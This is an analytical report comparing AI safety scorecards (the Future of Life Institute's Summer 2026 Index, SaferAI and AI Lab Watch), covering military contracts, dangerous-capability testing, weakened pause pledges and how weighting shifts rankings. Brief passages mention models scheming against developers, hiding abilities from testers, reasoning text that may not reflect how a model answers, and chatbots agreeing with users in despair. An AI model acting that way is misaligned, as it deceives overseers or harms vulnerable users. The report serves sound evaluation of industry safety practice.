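The other new indicator covers military use, which four companies have moved towards allowing since 2024. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses in January 2024. That November, Meta exempted American agencies and close allies from its ban, and Anthropic began supplying American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data company. The institute also counts Anthropic among the companies that reversed earlier bans. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. xAI and Mistral have openly sought defence work, and Mistral earns 10 to 15% of its revenue from it.

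Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which also had the most public fight with the Pentagon over limits. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract allowing any lawful use of its models because it insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously used only for foreign entities, and Anthropic sued. Two days after Anthropic published its refusal, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

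The panel criticised Anthropic mainly over the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February, which killed an estimated 175 to 180 people. *The Washington Post* reported that Claude may have been involved as part of a Palantir targeting system. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence. Amodei said such a use would not cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

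The dispute is partly about facts and partly about responsibility. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that a defence ministry has more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how to use a technology. On that view, a company that sells to an elected government needs few restrictions of its own. The institute holds that defence contracts can push companies to put speed ahead of safety and relax their rules, so outsiders should check whether companies keep to their stated limits. Lawful military use can still kill civilians, but a reviewer who thinks democracies need this technology could reasonably count a refusal to supply it against a company.

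The quality of the evidence also varies. In its findings, the Future of Life Institute writes that xAI is committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but its grading sheet attributes those words to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who was announcing that Grok would run on the Pentagon's network. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud face American allegations that they help China's military, and Z.ai and Alibaba deny them. The institute warned reviewers that some of these claims rest on reports it could not treat as settled.

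### Risk Assessment: tests that companies ran

Risk Assessment covers only tests that companies have already run on their flagship models. The tests mainly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, manipulation, and scheming (a model secretly working against its developers' intentions). Reviewers also look at elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools, letting it try a task many times, or using a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

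A company can do well here after finding that its model is dangerous, because the grade mostly measures how well the company looks for danger, though the scale that reviewers received also mentions how well it controls serious harms. OpenAI, which treated GPT-5.5 as reaching its High threshold for both biological and cyber risk, received a C+. Meta, which found that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, received a D+. Z.ai, which reported no details of any tests for such risks, received an F.

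Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the top grade, which is only a C+ because all three left large gaps. One reviewer called the lack of human uplift trials on all nine flagship models "a big threat vector". OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since it released GPT-5. Without such trials, a company has to infer from test scores how much a model would help someone with harmful intentions.

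No company reported hiring outsiders to check its safety tests and its interpretation of the results; all nine are marked "Not Mentioned" on that indicator. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, but the audits will check whether a company followed its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether its tests were good.

Outside testing before release is more common. Five outside organisations tested GPT-5.5, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's system card describes outside testing only by the UK institute, and one reviewer wrote that the company had a "minimal external footprint". Even OpenAI gave no outside tester more than about three weeks of continuous access, a short time to look for abilities a model might be hiding.

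One reviewer objected to the whole approach, calling the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". The reviewer also complained that companies did not discuss how they had chosen the risks. The reviewer did not name the missing risks, but people have already linked deaths to chatbots, and hardly any of the tests on the grading sheet cover that danger. If Risk Assessment included tests for whether a model encourages self-harm, it would cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. The sorting at the start of this section depends on what the companies choose to test, because the reviewers can grade only the tests that exist.

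The same reviewer's concern leads to a charge of "safety-washing", where companies present their products as safer than rivals' when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The warning is fair for the three C+ grades, which show that the leaders test more than other companies do but are weak evidence that the leaders' models are less likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

### Safety Frameworks and the weakened pledges to pause

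The evidence for Safety Frameworks is mainly the companies' published frameworks, which define catastrophe at different scales. Anthropic's regulatory compliance framework uses more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, which is close to California's legal definition. xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI uses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic" for even more extreme harms, such as a threat to humanity's existence.

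Scale alone does not separate the two kinds of harm. The Minab strike killed more people than Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds require, but the institute counts it under Current Harms because it has already happened and the question is what part a deployed system played.

Reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and gave it a B-. They credited its definitions and thresholds, its named official in charge of carrying out the policy, and its commitment to outside reviews. They praised Meta's strong analysis of how threats might unfold but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no frameworks, and each received a D-, partly for having a dedicated safety team. Reviewers also complained that companies rarely attach numbers to the thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has crossed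 one.

Their most serious complaint concerned pledges to pause. A company makes a unilateral pledge when it promises to stop developing or releasing a model that is too dangerous, whatever its competitors do. The four companies that, according to the reviewers, weakened their pledges did so in different ways:

- **Anthropic** replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Its current policy lets it justify going ahead partly by comparing its models and safeguards with those of rivals. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the decision.
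- **OpenAI** may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'.
- **Google DeepMind** effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- **Meta** has also backed away from its pause commitments.

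A reasonable argument for these conditions is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which could raise the total risk. But if every company's promise depends on what the others do, each can point to a competitor as the reason to continue, and none has to stop. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

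In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The institute points out that these offers depend on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that all can verify. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a loosely defined promise is much easier to make than the unilateral pledges it replaced, and the panel wants those pledges restored.

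Anthropic kept the best grade in the domain despite this. A framework can be more detailed than competitors' frameworks but less binding than its own earlier version, and a single letter grade combines both qualities.

### Existential Safety: why the best grade is a D+

Existential Safety concerns future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Its four indicators cover a company's strategy for controlling such systems, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grades, both D+, although the institute writes in its key findings only that no company exceeds a C-.

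Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy". The three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Several reviewers said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and risking an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek leave the matter largely to government guidance, an approach the institute's recommendations describe as "complete passivity".

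The panel also doubted the research that the leading companies rely on. Interpretability research tries to explain what a model is doing by examining its internal workings. One reviewer argued that it is inadequate as a main safety strategy because finding a problem does not prevent it, the method would catch most problems but not all, and looking inside the model ignores the setting in which people use it. Another common approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reviewers questioned whether that text shows how the model reached its answer.

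The panel is probably marking every company down for failing to solve an open scientific problem, how to control a system more capable than people. That would explain why the grades are so close together at the bottom. A company could object to this, but the companies are choosing to build such systems anyway, and the institute grades them against an absolute standard. A low grade for the whole industry is therefore meaningful, even if it does little to help a reader choose between companies.

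One reviewer used present harms to argue about future ones. Many companies treat alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers or users intend, as their main protection against catastrophe. The reviewer said that in some of the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, alignment is arguably working "too well". A chatbot that agrees with a user in despair or helps an attacker write malicious code is doing what it learned to do. If that is right, a company's record with today's chatbots is also evidence about whether its plans for more powerful systems would work.

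## How does SaferAI rate the same companies, and why does its ranking differ?

SaferAI scores only companies' written commitments. For its December 2025 study, it scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, and the same two companies lead the Index. But SaferAI ranked Meta (21%) above Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the Index and AI Lab Watch both rank Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI found more definite commitments in Meta's framework, and it gives Google DeepMind no credit for its safety research or the tests it has run.

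### How SaferAI marks a framework

SaferAI rates companies on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score.

Every criterion has a checklist of things that a framework should contain, and SaferAI gives one of seven marks:

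| Mark | What SaferAI found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some early thinking, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | A comprehensive, mature approach |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One criterion asks whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of risk it covers. The definition doesn't need a number. A company could describe a scenario, or it could use economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons. Three companies show how the marks work:

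- Meta got 75%. For each kind of risk, its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams on a large scale.
- xAI got 50%. It gives figures for deaths and damage from misuse but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model.
- Google DeepMind got 10%. It writes that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". It also declines to set any tolerance for misaligned models, because it considers its thresholds for them exploratory.

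A threshold specifies when a company will act, but outsiders can't judge whether it is in the right place without knowing how much harm the company would accept. This explains Google DeepMind's mark, which may look harsh for a framework that contains thresholds. SaferAI gives separate marks for the thresholds, the safeguards, and any argument that the two together keep risk within the tolerance. Google DeepMind had the best mark on the last criterion, 50%, because it explains why a more capable model needs stronger protection against theft.

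Even Meta earned its 75% for something fairly basic. A full risk tolerance would combine severity with probability, for example by accepting no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. No company has published anything like this. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm, but it got only 10% on the criterion for combining severity and probability because it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

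SaferAI also gives lower marks for discretionary wording, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". It argues that a framework should settle what a company will do before the danger appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can check. Google DeepMind lost marks for this when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. In version 2.0, the company promised to update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) through further testing, but version 3.0 allows updates "if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils with a role in these decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout a section of its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

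A company could fairly reply that nobody knows yet which safeguards will work, so a firm promise might lock it into the wrong one. SaferAI accepts that some changes may reflect what a company has learned, and on some criteria it gives credit for outside audits even without a firm public promise. The rule still favors companies whose lawyers allow firm commitments, so two companies that would behave identically in a crisis could get quite different marks.

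One researcher marked the first three dimensions, another marked governance, and two more checked all the marks for consistency. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words explaining the marks, with quotations from the frameworks and suggestions for improvement. It admits that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. But a company that thinks its mark is unfair can point to a sentence that SaferAI overlooked or misread. Companies can't do this with the Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

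### From 65 marks to one percentage

Within each dimension, SaferAI weights the criteria by how important it thinks they are. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a version of the risk identification criteria alongside its Summer 2025 Index. In that version, how well a company covers the risks that researchers have already described counts for 5% of the overall score (0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25), while whether it puts people with the right expertise on an internal search for unknown risks counts for about 1% (0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.25). A reader who thinks unknown risks deserve more can change the weights and recalculate the score.

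SaferAI's overall score is the unweighted average of its four dimension scores. For Anthropic, that is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, which SaferAI reports as 34%.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
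| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
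| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and no company reaches 50% in any dimension. Anthropic ranks first because of its governance. It has a named official responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report violations anonymously, and a trust outside the board that sees its safety reports. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead by about three points.

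SaferAI gave all twelve companies 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside testers write. Nine got 0% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three got no more than 10%. Protections against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. The Index's panel reached a similar conclusion about control from broader evidence, so this is one of the more reliable findings on either scorecard.

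### The "peer ceiling"

SaferAI estimates that a company could score 54% today by copying the best provisions its peers have already published. It calculated this "peer ceiling" by taking the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion and combining those marks with the usual weights. Amazon, for example, has the most detailed account of how it protects its models from theft. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has the only formal committee of managers for AI risk, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Because the ceiling is three times the median score, SaferAI suggests that low scores may come more from companies' choices than from limits on what is possible.

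The argument is strongest for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees for decades, so an AI company that lacks them probably hasn't tried very hard to get them. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, and SaferAI suggests that the methods may not exist yet, in which case even a willing company would have little to copy.

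The ceiling is probably somewhat optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI points out that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling also uses the highest of twelve marks on every criterion, so it is likely to include any that SaferAI gave too generously. A company could also reach 54% on paper without changing what it does.

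### Why present harms are missing

SaferAI rates companies' frameworks, most of which were written to deal with catastrophic risk, so it does not rate present harms. Its checklist for known risks suggests four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research. Protecting teenagers from a harmful chatbot barely raises a company's score, and failing to protect them does not lower it. Cohere's framework, which covers some present harms, came last. SaferAI did not mark Cohere down for including them, and gave it the best mark for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity. But Cohere wrote little about most of what the other criteria require.

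The first version of SaferAI's ratings, in October 2024, used all public documents, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI gives three reasons for no longer using system cards and papers. First, a framework is a continuing commitment, while a system card may only describe what a company did once. For instance, Anthropic described an open-ended search for harmful behaviour in a 2022 paper, but an outsider can't tell whether the company still does this if its current framework doesn't include it. Second, large companies publish much more than small ones, which could raise their scores. Third, system cards vary in depth, even within one company.

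This makes SaferAI's comparison fairer but narrower. A large company doesn't lose marks for attracting more lawsuits, and SaferAI doesn't have to decide how much to blame a company for what customers do with its model. But it also can't mark xAI down for the sexualised images people made with Grok, however many there were.

SaferAI's ratings leave out companies' conduct on catastrophic risk too. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. SaferAI also notes that Grok 4's cyberattack abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published the following month, dropped those thresholds. Readers would want a safety rating to reflect these events, but xAI's score covers only the wording of the final document.

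Companies without a published framework get no score. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai), had not published one by the time of the study. On SaferAI's scale, a missing framework would earn 0% on every criterion. Leaving these companies out makes Cohere, which kept its promise to publish, look like the worst company in the industry, when it is only the lowest-scoring one that published.

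### Quality, and the case of G42

SaferAI marks whether a framework describes a process, and it warns that it can't tell whether the process is any good. A company could earn a good mark for a clearly defined threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Anthropic got 75% for outside review of its policy, although the review it promised covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe.

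Like the Index, SaferAI may underrate a company that doesn't publish all its safety work and overrate one that claims to do more than it does. SaferAI argues that underrating the first company is acceptable because companies ought to publish this work. That is a reasonable standard for holding companies to account, but it is less useful for judging which company's next model is more likely to cause a disaster, since a careful but secretive company could be the safer one.

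SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which then came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses this help in the study. An adviser who knows the criteria will naturally recommend provisions that satisfy them, so the help could have raised G42's score without any deliberate favoritism. Such advice would tend to produce high marks like those G42 received for its risk committee, its outside audits and its plans for protecting models from theft. Those marks may reflect real improvements, but as far as SaferAI's disclosures show, no other company on the list had this kind of help. Leaving G42 out would lower the peer ceiling for governance but would not change the median or the range.

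### Scores from different years

In October 2024, SaferAI rated companies on a scale from 0 to 5 and reserved "strong" for grades above 4, according to its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. No company came close to "strong", and xAI scored lowest, as Chow reported at the time. By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentage scores, used the 65 criteria and rated only companies' frameworks, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

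Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than they had in 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and system cards, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, so the lower scores don't show that either company had become less careful. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored low despite some good research because it made few solid commitments in its policies. His comment explains the 2025 score, but not whether the company's practices had changed since 2024.

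The July and December 2025 scores are easier to compare, because SaferAI kept the method fixed. The overall scores hardly moved:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

Scores on individual dimensions changed more. In the SaferAI scores that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, Meta had 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind had 17%. By December, Meta had fallen to 23% and Google DeepMind had risen to 22%. Google DeepMind had a new framework that covered more kinds of risk. But SaferAI names only xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that updated their frameworks during its work, so Meta's ten-point fall probably came from a change in SaferAI's marking. Whenever one company's framework changed, SaferAI rechecked the other companies'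 marks to keep them consistent. That is good practice, but it suggests that a gap of a few points between two companies in one dimension doesn't mean much.

The December scores are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research centre. SaferAI had given Anthropic 50%, the joint highest mark, for its pledge to pause, but Anthropic has since weakened that pledge, so the mark no longer describes its policy. Its governance marks may be less outdated, since the Index's panel still credited it in 2026 with a named official in charge. SaferAI praised Anthropic for explaining the change publicly and at length, unlike companies that weakened their wording without giving reasons. By July 2026, the Future of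 Life Institute reported, all five companies in the table above had published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind for SaferAI and below it elsewhere

Researchers attribute disagreements between agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies to differences in scope, measurement and weight. Scope is what a rater chooses to cover, and measurement is how it judges each item. The same categories help explain the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind.

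SaferAI's own ranking is sensitive to how the four dimensions are weighted. The dimension scores in the table average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. Meta leads by six points in risk analysis, three in governance and one in identification, while Google DeepMind leads by seven in treatment. If SaferAI gave treatment 35% of the weight and split the rest equally among the other three dimensions, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

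AI Lab Watch had a much larger gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. Its scores on 13 July 2025 were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. (Google DeepMind had 20% when SaferAI made its own comparison.) The last column of this table shows how much each category contributed to the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

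| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Percentage points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
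| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Overall | 100% | 21% | 5% | about 16 |

Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in every AI Lab Watch category, so it would rank higher under any set of weights. The disagreement with SaferAI must therefore come from scope and measurement. Safety research accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two companies. This is a difference of scope, because SaferAI has no criterion for how much useful research a company produces. Risk assessment accounts for almost half of the gap, and the difference there is mostly one of measurement. Both raters consider testing for dangerous abilities, but AI Lab Watch looks at what companies have done, while SaferAI looks at what they have committed to do.

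Microsoft shows the same pattern. SaferAI gave it 18%, two points behind Google DeepMind, partly because the company names the executives responsible for managing risks and promises regular retesting. AI Lab Watch put the two companies 18 points apart. Google DeepMind's similar scores, 20% from SaferAI and 21% from AI Lab Watch, are a coincidence because the two ratings measure such different things.

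SaferAI gives a similar explanation for its disagreement with the other raters. It focuses on explicit commitments, while the others also use evidence such as research and system cards, and it concludes that the ratings complement each other. This explanation fits AI Lab Watch and the Index's overall score, which also covers present harms. It fits the Index's Safety Frameworks domain less well, because that domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and relies mainly on the same kind of document.

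In the Winter 2025 edition, published in the same month as SaferAI's study, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. By Summer 2026, Google DeepMind had a C and Meta a C-. The panel credited Meta with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats, which SaferAI had already counted in Meta's favor.

The panel's reviewers choose their own weights, which could explain some of the difference in Winter 2025. A reviewer who cared mostly about safeguards would prefer Google DeepMind even on SaferAI's marks. But only rather lopsided weights would turn SaferAI's near-tie into a gap of a full grade point, so measurement seems the more likely cause. SaferAI checks whether each commitment is explicit and marks it separately against a checklist. A panel reviewer gives one letter grade for the whole framework and can consider whether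 the company seems likely to follow through. Some reviewers may also have let a good opinion of Google DeepMind, based on its research, affect their grade for its framework, even though research belongs to a different domain. Outsiders can't check which of these happened.

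## How much does the ranking depend on the weight given to present harms?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the first three places in the Summer 2026 Index, in the same order, whether a reader counts only present harms, only catastrophic risk or any mixture of the two. The order of the other six companies changes as the weight on present harms rises. Meta falls from fourth place to sixth and xAI from fifth to eighth, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud climb from joint sixth to joint fourth.

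Recalculating a ranking with different weights is a standard check on any score that combines unlike things. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends this and similar checks, such as leaving items out or changing the scale or the rule for combining items. Its worked example ranks 23 countries on technology using five ways of setting the weights. Finland comes first or joint first under all five, while South Korea ranges from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. The Future of Life Institute's account of its method includes no such test, but readers can do a rough one with the published letter grades.

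### What the letters leave out

The test can only be rough, because the letters hide the exact domain scores. This table shows how much each company loses when its overall score is the average of its six letters:

| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 0.06 |
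| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Companies with Fs tend to lose the most when letters replace scores, because an F covers every score below 0.7, while the other letters cover bands of 0.3 or 0.4. Z.ai, with three Fs, drops behind Alibaba Cloud, but the other seven companies keep their places. Those seven also keep their places if the American grade points are replaced with a scale that has equal steps between letters. The letters are therefore good enough to compare companies that are far apart, but not to separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud.

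### Present harms against catastrophic risk

The simplest comparison leaves out the two domains that cover both kinds of harm (Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing). Each company then has two numbers, its grade for Current Harms and the average of its grades for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. The weight on Current Harms is w, and the weight on the catastrophic-risk average is 1 − w. The Index counts one domain on present harms and three on catastrophic risk, which corresponds to w = 0.25. The table shows each company's combined score, with its rank in brackets, for values of w from 0 (catastrophic risk only) to 1 (present harms only).

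| Company | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.10 (1) | 2.25 (1) | 2.40 (1) | 2.70 (1) |
| OpenAI | 1.97 (2) | 1.98 (2) | 1.98 (2) | 2.00 (joint 2) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.77 (3) | 1.83 (3) | 1.88 (3) | 2.00 (joint 2) |
| Meta | 1.00 (4) | 0.93 (4) | 0.85 (6) | 0.70 (joint 6) |
| Z.ai | 0.23 (joint 6) | 0.60 (joint 5) | 0.97 (joint 4) | 1.70 (joint 4) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.23 (joint 6) | 0.60 (joint 5) | 0.97 (joint 4) | 1.70 (joint 4) |
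| xAI | 0.57 (5) | 0.43 (7) | 0.28 (8) | 0.00 (joint 8) |
| DeepSeek | 0.00 (joint 8) | 0.18 (8) | 0.35 (7) | 0.70 (joint 6) |
| Mistral | 0.00 (joint 8) | 0.00 (9) | 0.00 (9) | 0.00 (joint 8) |

Meta did better than Z.ai on testing and on its safety framework but worse on Current Harms, although Meta's missing benchmark results may account for part of the Current Harms gap.

To find the weight at which Z.ai catches up with Meta, set their two scores equal:

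0.7w + 1.0(1 − w) = 1.7w + 0.233(1 − w)

1.0 − 0.3w = 0.233 + 1.467w

0.767 = 1.767w

w = 0.43

Z.ai leads when the weight on Current Harms (w) is above 0.43, or about 2.3 times the weight of each catastrophic domain. xAI leads Z.ai only when w is below 0.16, which is less than the Index's own weight for Current Harms. DeepSeek overtakes xAI at w = 0.45.

Changing the weights can cause few reorderings beyond these. Nine companies make 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one company's letter grades are at least as good as the other's in all six domains. No choice of weights can reverse the order of those pairs, though it can produce ties. The other five pairs are Meta with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI with Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. In each, the company with the better grades on catastrophic risk has the worse grade for Current Harms. Anthropic has the best letter grade, alone or tied, in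 every domain. The institute puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, where both have a C+ and their exact scores can differ by at most about 0.4. OpenAI could come first only if that domain counted for at least 57% of the overall score, with the rest shared equally among the other domains.

The crossing points are estimates because the exact decimals are unpublished. Meta's Current Harms score, for example, could be anything from 0.7 to just under 1.0, and Z.ai's Existential Safety score could be anything from 0 to just under 0.7. But a company's six exact scores must average to its published overall score, which rules out many combinations. Within those limits, the crossing between Meta and Z.ai lies between about 0.28 and 0.57. Meta is therefore ahead at w = 0.25 whatever the decimals are, but either company could lead if both kinds of harm get equal weight.

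The result for xAI is weaker. xAI and Z.ai swap places when the weight on present harms is at most about 0.22, and they may not swap at all. If Z.ai's exact scores in all three catastrophic domains are near the top of their bands and xAI's are near the bottom, Z.ai leads even when present harms have zero weight.

Adding back the two shared domains makes Meta harder to overtake, because it has better grades in both than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Current Harms now counts for 17% of the overall score. If the shared domains keep their third of the score, Alibaba Cloud would take fourth place from Meta once Current Harms counted for 37%, and Z.ai would pass Meta at 44%.

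### Stated weight and effective weight

All six domains have a stated weight of one sixth, but they don't have the same influence on the ranking, because a domain affects the order only if companies score differently in it. If every company got a C in one domain, that domain would add the same amount to every score and could not change the order, even with a weight of 90%.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. In their example, a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally gives each a weight of one third. But if publications vary much more among professors than the other two (a variance of 7 against 1), they account for about 78% of the variation in the overall score, and teaching and administration for under 2% each. Putting the three on the same scale doesn't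 fully solve the problem. If professors who teach well also tend to do well on administration, both will have more influence on the overall score than publications. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, warn that weights can have a large and often unnoticed effect on rankings.

A domain's effective weight, a concept that psychologists who study testing introduced in the late 1960s, is one measure of its actual influence. It is the covariance between the domain's weighted grades and the overall scores (how far the two rise and fall together), divided by the variance of the overall scores. The domains' effective weights add up to 100%. Calculated from the letter grades, the effective weight of Existential Safety is 0.076 / 0.714 = 10.7%.

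| Domain | Lowest and highest grade points | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Squared correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and Accountability | 0 to 3.0 | 1.04 | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| Risk Assessment | 0 to 2.3 | 1.01 | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Information Sharing | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.95 | 18.5% | 0.98 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 to 2.7 | 0.93 | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Current Harms | 0 to 2.7 | 0.90 | 14.6% | 0.67 |
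| Existential Safety | 0 to 1.3 | 0.57 | 10.7% | 0.90 |

The standard deviation, which measures how far the grades typically are from their average, is smallest for Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies have an F and the best grade is a D+. Because these grades vary so little, the domain has about two thirds of the influence that its stated weight suggests. The three catastrophic domains together have an effective weight of 47% instead of their stated 50%, the two shared domains have 38% instead of 33%, and Current Harms has 14.6% instead of 16.7%. These figures depend on which companies are in the Index. If it included only the lower six, the effective weight of Existential Safety would be zero, because all six have an F.

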